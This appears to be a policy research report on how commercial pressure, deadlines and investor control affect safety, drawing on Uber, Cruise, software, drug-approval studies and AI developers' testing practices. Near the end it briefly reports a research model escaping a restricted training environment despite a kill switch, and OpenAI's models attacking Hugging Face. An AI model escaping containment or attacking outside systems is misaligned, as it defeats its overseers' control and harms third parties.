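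Cheaper technology was one reason investors' control of start-up boards declined. In 2006 Amazon began renting out computing power over the internet, so many start-ups no longer had to buy their own servers. Investors' control then fell more in the industries that benefited most. Founders also kept more control where investors had more unspent money, which suggests that investors give up power when they have to compete for deals.

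Frontier AI developers need far more outside money than those start-ups did, so the first of these causes should have given their investors more power. But so many investors wanted shares that founders could keep control anyway. At most start-ups, founders eventually lose control. Ewens and Malenko found that investors controlled 62% of boards by the fourth funding round. By Anthropic's Series H, an investor-elected director held only one of its seven board seats.

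Start-up boards often pass through a stage in which neither founders nor investors have a majority and independent directors can break a tie. These directors were more common when an investor had a record of replacing chief executives, and less common when the investor and founder had worked together before. Ewens and Malenko conclude that one of their jobs is to mediate between the two groups. Anthropic's trust-elected directors have a similar position.

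### When investors improve conduct

Investors who control a board may be a good influence. Dyck and colleagues found less fraud at companies where control of the board was shared than at those where executives controlled it, and less still where investors did. They also cite two older studies of venture-backed companies. Baker and Gompers (2003) found that these companies had more independent boards at their IPOs, using listings up to 1987. Hochberg (2012) found that they adopted better governance after listing, using data from 1983 to 1994.

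In a November 2025 draft of their study, Dyck and colleagues found less fraud when the lead investor had a strong record of successful investments. *Once Bitten, Twice Shy* reports that venture capital firms made fewer new investments after a start-up had defrauded them, which suggests they became more careful. The founders involved seem to have suffered less, since in the six years after an accusation they started as many new venture-backed companies as similar founders who had not been accused.

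These results are more consistent with the traditional view that investors restrain founders than with a simple view that investors push them into misconduct. Broughman and Wansley could reply that investors deliberately gave up control as part of a bargain with founders to pursue risky growth. Both accounts predict more fraud where founders are in charge, but they differ on whether giving investors more power would help. The fraud data cannot resolve this, because investors with a majority may behave differently from investors who chose to do without one.

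Fraud is also an imperfect stand-in for unsafe conduct. In the SEC cases, 89% of the frauds harmed investors and 6.5% harmed the general public. About 70% involved false statements about finances and 24% false statements about products. Investors have much more reason to stop a founder from lying to them than to stop a risk that falls on strangers. Theranos did both kinds of harm, because its false claims about the faulty blood tests it sold misled patients and doctors as well as investors. But a company can be honest with its shareholders and still release a dangerous product. The fraud data are therefore more informative about safety disclosure than about safety practice.

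### Uber's fatal crash in 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The case resembles the deployment of an AI system in that Uber was testing unfinished software among people who had not agreed to take part. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published a detailed account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

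The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at 45 miles per hour when its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and as a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it didn't predict her path correctly. It determined that a collision was imminent with 1.2 seconds left. By then the car could not avoid her within the braking limits Uber had set, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. Uber left that to the person in the driver's seat, who was looking down while a television show streamed on her phone.

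Volvo's own emergency braking could have helped, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. In simulations, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and cut the speed at impact to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber and Volvo told investigators that the two systems were incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. The NTSB's main objection was that Uber's replacement lacked some of the Volvo system's functions, not that Uber had replaced the system.

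Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one about five months before the crash, according to Streetsblog, which cites Bloomberg. The remaining operator had more to do and nobody beside her to notice if she stopped watching the road. Cameras recorded the operators, but Uber rarely checked the video. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's video, although earlier checks had caught 18 others breaking the rule against using phones.

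Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no manager responsible only for safety and no formal safety plan. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision as contributing factors, and traced them to an "inadequate safety culture". It also criticised Arizona's oversight and noted that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk with drugs in her system. The NTSB did not mention investors or deadlines in its statement of causes.

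Journalists found more evidence of time pressure. Business Insider spoke to seven current and former employees and saw internal emails and other documents. The employees said that, despite many safety warnings, senior managers were preoccupied with giving Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, a pleasant demonstration ride, due around April. According to a Business Insider account, emergency braking was switched off partly to impress him. Matousek's *Uber employees were reportedly panicking to give their new CEO a glitch-free ride* cites a New York Times report that the cars were also struggling to meet internal goals.

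The employees' account of the demonstration and the technical explanation can both be true. Incompatible equipment explains why Volvo's system was off, but not why Uber's own software would not brake hard to soften a crash. Sudden braking for false alarms makes a ride unpleasant, so a team preparing a demonstration had a reason to prefer smooth braking. The account is plausible, but the employees are unnamed and the NTSB did not adopt it.

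Sherman (2018), in *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality*, describes a leaked email in which an employee, Robbie Miller, warned senior managers that the cars were having frequent accidents.

Uber grew quickly on venture capital and often clashed with regulators, but its co-founder Travis Kalanick was no longer running it when it made the cut to one operator and planned the demonstration. He had resigned as chief executive in June 2017, after several large investors demanded it, and Khosrowshahi had replaced him. Kalanick was still a director, but Uber abolished its extra-vote shares in January 2018, when SoftBank's investment closed. Removing a founder does not quickly repair a company's safety culture, and employees can feel as much pressure to win a professional manager's approval as an investor's.

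The Uber crash is better evidence about the effects of financial pressure. The self-driving unit earned almost nothing and depended on Uber's management to keep paying for it, much as a start-up depends on its investors for the next round. Giving the chief executive a smooth ride was a kind of milestone, so the unit had reason to improve what he could notice from the passenger seat. He could not have noticed that a second operator's attention and a safety plan were missing.

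The consequences for the company were mild. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber's self-driving unit could still raise money after Herzberg's death. Thirteen months later, in April 2019, Toyota, its supplier Denso and SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to invest $1 billion in the unit at a valuation of $7.25 billion. Uber had restored a second operator and made other safety improvements by then, so the investors may have thought the problem was solved.

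### What Cruise left out in 2023

Cruise, a self-driving car company owned mainly by General Motors, gave an incomplete account of an incident in which its technology injured someone.

In August 2023, California allowed Cruise to sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On October 2, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, but struck her and stopped on top of her. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, which it was programmed to respond to by pulling over, so the car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries.

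Cruise met with several government agencies the next day. Its staff played, or tried to play, a video of the whole event, but did not mention the dragging. Poor internet connections probably prevented some officials from seeing that part clearly. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration and showed reporters a shorter video that ended at the first impact. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which said it learned about the dragging from another agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24.

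Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and published its report in January 2024. The lawyers found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings with officials ended. They blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Senior managers had concentrated on correcting news stories that wrongly blamed Cruise for the first collision. The lawyers concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to deceive regulators, and that staff had expected the video to show officials what happened without further explanation.

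Federal prosecutors took a harsher view, and in November 2024 Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The law firm was working for Cruise, which is a reason to give its milder conclusion less weight. But the two findings partly concern different things, since the lawyers considered the company's dealings with officials as a whole and the criminal case was about a written report.

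Cruise also paid $1.5 million to the federal car safety regulator and $112,500 to California's utilities commission. The three penalties total about $2.1 million, which is trivial compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors spent on the company. Losing its permits harmed Cruise much more. It stopped its driverless service across the country. Kyle Vogt, its co-founder and chief executive, resigned in November 2023, and the company laid off about a quarter of its staff in December. A year later, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the cost and growing competition.

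Cruise was under heavy commercial pressure. It was losing more than $700 million a quarter and expanding into new cities, and General Motors had told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. These plans depended on permission to operate, which bad publicity about one crash threatened. Cruise therefore had a strong reason to emphasise the other driver's fault and say little about its own car.

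Cruise fits the argument about founder control less well. Vogt ran the company, but General Motors owned about 80% of the shares and could have replaced him at any time. General Motors also had a valuable brand and a large car business to protect, which is supposed to make a big corporate investor careful. Its control didn't prevent the omission, perhaps because its representatives did not supervise conversations with regulators. That control did make the response faster, since Vogt left within seven weeks.

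Waymo, Cruise's main competitor in San Francisco, further complicates the comparison. It belongs to Alphabet, whose founders hold most of the votes, and like Cruise, it lost large amounts of money developing driverless cars. It kept its permits and continued to carry passengers when Cruise had to stop.

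## What do deadlines and financial targets do to safety in software and other industries?

The Uber and Cruise crashes suggest how commercial pressure might affect safety, but two cases cannot show how often it does. Researchers have looked for the effect across thousands of workplaces and hundreds of medicines. Software is the industry most like AI, but most of the research on the effect there is theory and interviews, and the best measurements come from other industries.

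### Selling first and fixing later

Software companies routinely release products that still contain bugs. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models why this can be profitable. In the model, a company decides when to release a program and how much to spend on repairing it afterwards. More testing removes bugs but postpones sales. The published version of *Sell First, Fix Later* explains that a finished patch costs almost nothing to copy, so repairing a million copies costs about the same as repairing a thousand. A company that expects more customers therefore has a lower cost per customer for each repair and a stronger reason to release early.

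Suppose a company makes a profit of $10 a month from each customer, so three more months of testing would cost it $30 per customer. If it releases now, refunds and support calls will cost it $12 per customer, and patching will cost $9 million more than fixing the same bugs before launch. Releasing now therefore gains $18 per customer but adds $9 million in patching costs. The company breaks even at 500,000 customers, so with 100,000 it makes more by waiting, while with a million it makes an extra $9 million by releasing now.

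Early release can also benefit customers, who get to use the program sooner. In the model, a company with no competitors releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. When Arora and colleagues add a competitor, the company that offers customers more value releases earlier and with more bugs than the monopolist would, and spends more on patches.

The calculation leaves out harm to people who never bought the program. If criminals exploit the bugs in the example to steal $20 million from them, the company with a million customers still makes its extra $9 million.

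Fixing software after release also fails when the patch comes too late. Uber could rewrite its software after Elaine Herzberg's death, but that could not save her. A patch also protects only the computers on which people install it. *The Attack of the Clones* tracked repairs to 1,593 security flaws in ten popular Windows programs on 8.4 million computers. Some computers had two copies of the faulty code, so an owner could patch one, believe the problem was solved and remain open to attack through the other.

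An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers has an advantage here, because it can replace the model for every user at once. It cannot replace copies that people have downloaded or stolen, or take back weapon-making instructions that the model has already given someone.

### Shortcuts at software start-ups

Software start-ups typically do not strictly follow any formal development method, according to *Software Startup Practices* (2021). One explanation is the Greenfield Startup Model, which Carmine Giardino and colleagues (2016) built from interviews at 13 start-ups. The companies had little money and did not yet know whether anyone wanted their product, so they released it as quickly as possible to find out. They gave quality a low priority and built up technical debt (shortcuts in the code that make later changes slower and riskier). When customers arrived, the companies had to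 rebuild parts of the product while trying to grow.

*Analysis of Software Engineering Practices in General Software and Machine Learning Startups* (2023), a review of earlier research, reports that most start-ups have little or no quality assurance and that many regard standard development practices as a waste of time. However, one study it covers, based on 14 interviews with chief executives and chief technology officers, found that tools and processes supported most development work.

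These shortcuts may well be sensible for a company with fifty users, because careful engineering is wasted on a product that nobody wants and a bug can't hurt many people. A frontier AI developer releases its models to far more people, so it has much less excuse for taking them. The interviews covered how companies work and did not measure how much harm their products did.

Data breaches are a more direct measure of harm. In *When Growth Opportunities Meet Cybersecurity Risk*, Frost, Tripathi and Zhuang (2024) used the wording of business texts to identify companies with high growth prospects, and found that they were bigger targets for breaches. Those more aware of information technology defended themselves better. Companies with high growth prospects kept investing strongly after a breach.

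Fast-growing companies may be breached because they have more worth stealing rather than because they are careless. The same ambiguity applies to a study of 1,014 breaches at American companies, described in UCCS's *How data breaches inform company methods and policies*. Repeat breaches were more common at large companies and at those that spent more on research, equipment and advertising. AI developers have valuable models to steal, so they probably face more attacks however careful they are.

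### Injuries at companies that just meet their forecasts

Financial analysts publish forecasts of listed companies' profits, and a company's share price can fall sharply if it misses one. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) gives the example of eBay, whose shares fell 22% when its profit for the last quarter of 2004 was one cent per share below the forecast. Managers who expect to miss a forecast slightly therefore have a strong incentive to raise profit enough to meet it.

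*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) used injury records from individual workplaces at 868 American companies between 2002 and 2011 to test whether workers are hurt more often when companies narrowly meet earnings forecasts. About one worker in 24 was injured or became ill at companies that met or just beat their forecasts, compared with one in 27 at those that missed or comfortably beat them, according to OHS Insider. After adjusting for other differences, the rate was 5% to 15% higher when a company only just reached its forecast.

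Companies that comfortably beat their forecasts did not have more injuries, as they should have if unusually busy years were raising both profits and injuries. Caskey and Ozel also found heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, such as training and maintenance, at the companies that did have more injuries. The pattern is what one would expect if some managers knowingly traded safety for profit, though the study can't prove that they did.

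Attention from analysts may also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found that companies followed by more analysts had lower injury rates, especially where internal governance was weak or few workers in the industry were unionized. Managers also talked about safety more often on investor calls when more analysts took part. This is compatible with forecasts harming safety in the short term, because analysts may notice a poor safety record over several years, while managers just short of a forecast are tempted to neglect safety in a particular quarter.

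### Injuries after private-equity buyouts

A private-equity fund typically buys a whole company, partly with borrowed money, and hopes to sell it at a profit some years later. In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020) found that injuries fell after such buyouts, although critics expect private-equity owners to cut costs at workers' expense.

One study compared the change in injuries at 13,452 workplaces, belonging to 244 listed American companies that private equity funds bought between 1997 and 2007, with the change at workplaces of similar size in the same industry. From the four years before a buyout to the four years after it, annual injuries fell by 0.74 to 1.00 per 100 employees relative to the comparison group, or 11.1% to 15.0% of the earlier rate. Safety inspectors who arrived unannounced also found fewer violations, so the companies were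 probably not just hiding injuries.

The new owners had a financial reason to want fewer injuries. Safety violations bring fines, and companies whose injury rates fell further were more likely to return to the stock market, which is usually the most profitable way for a fund to sell. Executives told the researchers that the new owners collected more information, sometimes including safety records, and monitored it more closely.

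Relief from short-term pressure may have helped reduce injuries. The fall in injuries was larger at companies that had many analysts, shareholders who traded often, or accounts that showed more profit than cash coming in. An earlier draft, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2018), treated this as evidence that market pressure had contributed to injuries, and reported no fall at companies that were already private. The 2020 version calls any such conclusion speculative.

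Injuries fell less after buyouts that used more borrowed money, though the study had debt figures for only some of the companies. Anthropic's minimum payments for computing power resemble debt in that the company owes them even in a bad year.

### Stock options and product recalls

*Throwing caution to the wind* (Gilroy, 2015) explains that boards give chief executives stock options partly to make them less cautious. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed today. If that price is $100 and the share rises to $150, the holder gains $50. If the share falls to $50, the holder lets the option lapse and loses nothing, while someone who bought the share at $100 loses $50.

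*Throwing Caution to the Wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) found that companies were more likely to recall a product, and had more recalls, when stock options made up a larger share of the chief executive's pay. The data cover a large sample of companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medicines, medical devices and most food. Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety, because a careful company may recall a product that a careless one would leave on sale.

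Options had a weaker effect on chief executives who had founded the company or held the job for a long time. Founders often own many ordinary shares, so a disaster costs them money whatever their options are worth. They may also take more pride in the product. Either explanation would favour founder control, but the study compared how founders and other executives responded to options. It did not show that founders' companies had fewer recalls overall.

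Elon Musk's target-linked shares in SpaceX work somewhat like options. But he owns far more shares outright, so he would still lose a great deal if the company's value fell.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Releasing an AI model is like approving a medicine, in that experts have limited time to judge a product whose worst effects may appear only after many people have used it.

A 1992 law let the FDA collect fees from drug companies and, in return, set deadlines for its reviews. The FDA had to finish nine in ten reviews on time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) shows that the deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs. Approvals of standard drugs clustered in the twelfth month under the original twelve-month deadline, then in the tenth month after the deadline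 changed to ten months. There had been no such clusters before the law.

It is much less certain that those last-minute approvals were worse. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that they were, but the FDA found errors in their data. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* reports the corrected figures Carpenter published, in which 15% of 88 drugs approved on deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 5% of 226 others. That is only about 13 drugs against 11, so reclassifying a few could change the result considerably.

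The 2012 study covered 337 drugs. Compared with the others, drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of receiving a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons.

*Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, re-examined the question with corrected data and more explanatory factors, and concluded that the relationship was "neither robust nor statistically significant". A later study by FDA officials, described by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, examined more than 200 drugs and could not predict safety problems from how close to the deadline an approval came. The FDA had an interest in finding no link, and with only 11 withdrawals in the sample, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

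Nicholas Downing and colleagues also found this pattern. In their study, drugs approved near the deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety problems, according to HealthDay. But drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the rest, so a fast review is evidently not dangerous in itself. Reviews of simple cases may finish early while difficult ones run up against the deadline. If so, the difficult drugs might have caused more problems even if the FDA had unlimited time to review them.

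Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied drug approvals around dates with no legal importance. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64% of approvals came in December, more than twice the average for other months. In American and European data, drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects. They were no more novel than other drugs, and the problems were worse when an unusually large share of the year's approvals fell in December.

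Cohen and colleagues found that drugs whose normal review period was due to end in December did not have more adverse effects. This raises doubt about whether hurried December reviews caused the harm, because drugs due that month should then have shown at least some of it. Cohen and colleagues instead take the result as a sign that the drugs themselves were not to blame. Their estimate that rushed reviews caused 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year assumes that the reviews were the cause, and leaves out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner.

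These regulators faced no pressure from investors and no rule requiring them to finish by New Year. Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators hurry to approve drugs because people can count approvals immediately, while a drug's harms take years to appear and nobody sees the harms that a rejection prevents. Staff at an AI company could rush a launch for the same reason, even if its shareholders were patient.

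### Who gains and who gets hurt

Pressure from owners can make a company safer or more dangerous. Injuries fell at companies wholly owned by private-equity funds, which bear most of the cost of accidents through fines and a lower sale price. Recalls rose under chief executives with stock options, who gain from success and lose little from failure. Workers who own shares are themselves at risk of injury. Rutgers (2024) reports that employee share ownership affects workplace safety about as much as a trade union does, although safer companies may also be more likely to adopt it.

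Most of the harm in these studies fell on workers, customers and patients, so the good results under long-term owners may not extend to an AI catastrophe that mainly harms people with no connection to the developer.

| Study | Pressure | Outcome | Size | How well it carries over to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Sales lost by waiting | Earlier release with more bugs in large markets | Theory only | Well for ordinary bugs; badly for harm that a patch can't undo |
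| Giardino and colleagues | Little money, unproven product | Technical debt | 13 start-ups; no measure of harm | Fits new developers better than large ones |
| Frost and colleagues | High growth prospects | More data breaches | Direction only | Fairly well for theft of models, but may reflect more attacks rather than less care |
| Caskey and Ozel | Profit forecasts | More injuries | 5% to 15% higher | Fairly well for listed developers; the harm falls on staff and shows quickly |
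| Cohn and colleagues | Purchase by a private-equity fund | Fewer injuries | 11.1% to 15.0% lower | Only for harm that costs the owners money |
| Wowak and colleagues | Chief executive's stock options | More recalls; weaker effect for founders | Direction only | Depends on how a developer pays its leaders |
| Carpenter and colleagues | Legal review deadlines | More withdrawals and severe warnings | Odds 6.92 and 3.27 times as high; FDA officials dispute this | Similar kind of decision, but regulators don't profit from approval |
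| Cohen and colleagues | Year-end, with no formal deadline | More reported adverse effects | About 20% more | Suggests that launch dates could matter even without investors |

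## Have short timelines cut safety work at AI developers?

Deadlines and financial targets have sometimes harmed safety in other industries. The direct evidence about AI developers is thinner and varies in quality. It consists of the companies' published policies, statements by a few named people, and newspaper reports that rely on anonymous sources.

### Anthropic holds back Claude in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it until March 2023. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay published that month, the company said it had used the model for safety research first because it did not want to speed up AI progress. It released Claude once the gap with other companies' public models had narrowed.

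The reason for the delay comes from Anthropic's own account, but the delay itself is documented. Anthropic had raised $580 million in April 2022, and its investors did not stop it from waiting.

Waiting was also easier then than now. Nobody knew how many people would pay for a chatbot, and Anthropic had almost no customers to lose. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Claude went on sale less than four months later.

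### GPT-4o and Google's conference in 2024

OpenAI announced its GPT-4o model on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressure to rush through a new testing process to meet the launch date. One unnamed person said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. Someone from the testing team said the team had squeezed the work into a week but had finished it.

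In September, The Wall Street Journal reported that the staff had nine days and worked 20 hours a day because executives wanted to launch before Google's event. According to its sources, a later analysis found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal limit for persuasion, the ability to change people's minds. OpenAI's own report on the model, published in August, rated that risk as medium, a level the company's rules allowed.

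OpenAI admitted that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners. Both newspapers relied largely on anonymous sources, and some of the same people may have spoken to both. Still, the dispute was about whether the tests were good enough, and nobody seems to have claimed that the staff had plenty of time.

Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's research on controlling AI more capable than people, made a broader complaint the same week. He resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had struggled to get enough computing power, a shortage that can reduce safety work even if no tests are shortened. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, but he had direct knowledge of his own team's resources.

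### From months to days in 2025

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers for safety testing from months to days (Chivers, 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that GPT-4 had six months of testing before its release in 2023, while some newer models had less than a week. A person then testing one of OpenAI's models called the change "reckless". Someone who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

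OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could explain much of the change. Software can ask a model thousands of questions in an afternoon, so a week of testing in 2025 may have covered more than a month did in 2022. Automation helps less with finding dangers that nobody has written a test for, because people tend to find those when experts have time to invent new ways to misuse a model.

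A few days later, METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, said on the record that it had examined OpenAI's new o3 model in a relatively short time and with simple tools. This is better evidence than an anonymous complaint, but it covers only the access OpenAI gave METR, not OpenAI's own testing.

The dates of one 2026 release give a rough minimum for the time available for safety work. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said on August 7 that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming Astra model and that it was slowing the model down. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, so it had at least 27 days after the warning to test the model and improve its safeguards, three times the nine days reported for GPT-4o. But Astra was the model that worried OpenAI most, so its schedule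 is weak evidence about ordinary releases.

The time between finishing a model and launching it is also becoming a worse measure of safety work, because developers that check their models during training may need less time at the end. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

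### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework four days after the Financial Times report. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the revision also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. A year earlier, GPT-4o had allegedly exceeded the company's limit for persuasion risk.

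Anthropic's 2024 policy also allowed it to lower its safeguards if a careless rival had already reached the same level of capability, and Google DeepMind warned that it might follow its own framework only if other developers adopted similar measures.

The argument for such clauses is reasonable for misuse but much weaker for accidents. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one model that will give it, so a company prevents little harm by refusing if a rival's model already helps. But if two companies each train a model that might escape their control, the second model adds a danger of its own. And if every developer has a clause like this, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them.

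Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed the original 2023 commitment to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Time magazine reported that Anthropic now promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

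Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also blamed the lack of regulation and the difficulty of telling whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. In place of the pause, it promised regular public reports on its models' risks and a list of safety goals.

This is the best-documented case of competition weakening a safety commitment, because Anthropic published both versions and a named executive gave the reason. However, a weaker promise to pause doesn't necessarily mean less testing or research. Anthropic made the revision in the same month that it raised $30 billion, but there is no public evidence that investors asked for the change.

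In an amended prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its revised policy's definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress. Reaching that threshold would trigger extra safety rules, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

### What does a week of waiting cost?

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.956 billion, or about $1.29 billion a week. If 80% of it came from models less than six months old, those models would have brought in about $1.03 billion a week. How much of this a delay would cost depends on how many customers would buy less or go elsewhere during it.

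| Share of new-model revenue lost | Cost of one week | Cost of six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $52 million | $310 million |
| 20% | $206 million | $1.24 billion |

Anthropic can afford this. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), and even the largest figure in the table is less than 1% of that. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth that quarter by about $600 million, which is as much as a delay of three weeks would cost at the 20% rate, or nearly twelve weeks at the 5% rate.

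The true cost could be far lower. Customers who are waiting for a new model usually keep paying for the old one. A company that is short of computing power may also be unable to serve all the customers a new model would attract. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much of its capacity (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Anthropic spent $5 billion on expensive short-term computing in the third quarter, so it was probably short of capacity too, and lower demand would have saved it some of that money.

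It could also be much higher, because Anthropic is growing fast. Revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, or about 3% a week. If releasing a model one week late set back all of Anthropic's later growth by a week, revenue in the next quarter would be about $700 million lower, and the gap would remain after that.

Customers who leave may not come back either. Two weeks after its launch, Astra accounted for about 13% of the business AI spending tracked by Ramp, an expense management company, compared with about 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). Some investors were not worried, because they expected the lead to change hands repeatedly and large companies take a long time to replace a supplier.

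None of these figures includes the cost of an accident that waiting might prevent.

### The delays of 2026

If commercial pressure always won, developers would not have stopped work in 2026, but both OpenAI and Anthropic did.

OpenAI acted first. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, it gave two reasons for slowing down: its models' attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources into safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). Astra went on sale sixteen days later.

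TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026) reports that a research model escaped from a restricted training environment on September 20 through a gap in OpenAI's network filtering. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It later said the decision put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The disadvantage may have been smaller than it sounds, because computers that are not training a model can serve customers, and OpenAI had too few computers to serve its subscribers that month.

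Both pauses followed something going wrong. They show that OpenAI will stop after an incident or a clear warning, but not that it allows enough time for safety work before anything goes wrong.

Anthropic's delay is better evidence of caution for that reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive announced on November 30 that it had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks was meant to give staff time to improve security and alignment, and Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

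Outsiders cannot easily check how much work stopped. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. Independent evaluators may be able to check, because Anthropic has begun giving them access similar to an employee's.

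Even a genuine delay may not postpone dangerous AI by much. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that Anthropic's training delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) explains that the effect is small because research continues during the delay, though the model probably underestimates it slightly. The 14-day wait would matter more, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if developers kept to it as progress accelerated.

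In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He was comparing the delay with Anthropic's lead over its rivals, while the forecasters were considering how much it would postpone dangerous AI. A delay can therefore set the company back considerably against its rivals and still postpone dangerous AI only slightly. Neither measure includes what Anthropic's staff do with the six weeks. If they make the next model much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later.

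### Is the pressure from investors, rivals or the developers' own beliefs?

Developers may hurry because investors want growth, because a rival might take their customers, or because they believe very capable AI will arrive soon and want to be the ones who build it. The likely reason differs from one episode to another.

| Episode | Kind of evidence | Apparent source of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's short testing, 2024 | Anonymous reports; OpenAI disputed the harm | A rival's conference |
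| Leike's complaint, 2024 | Named witness | Products in general |
| Testing cut to days, 2025 | Anonymous report with eight sources | Competition |
| OpenAI's clause about rivals, 2025 | Company document | Rivals' weaker safeguards |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, 2026 | Company document and named executive | Rivals and fast progress |
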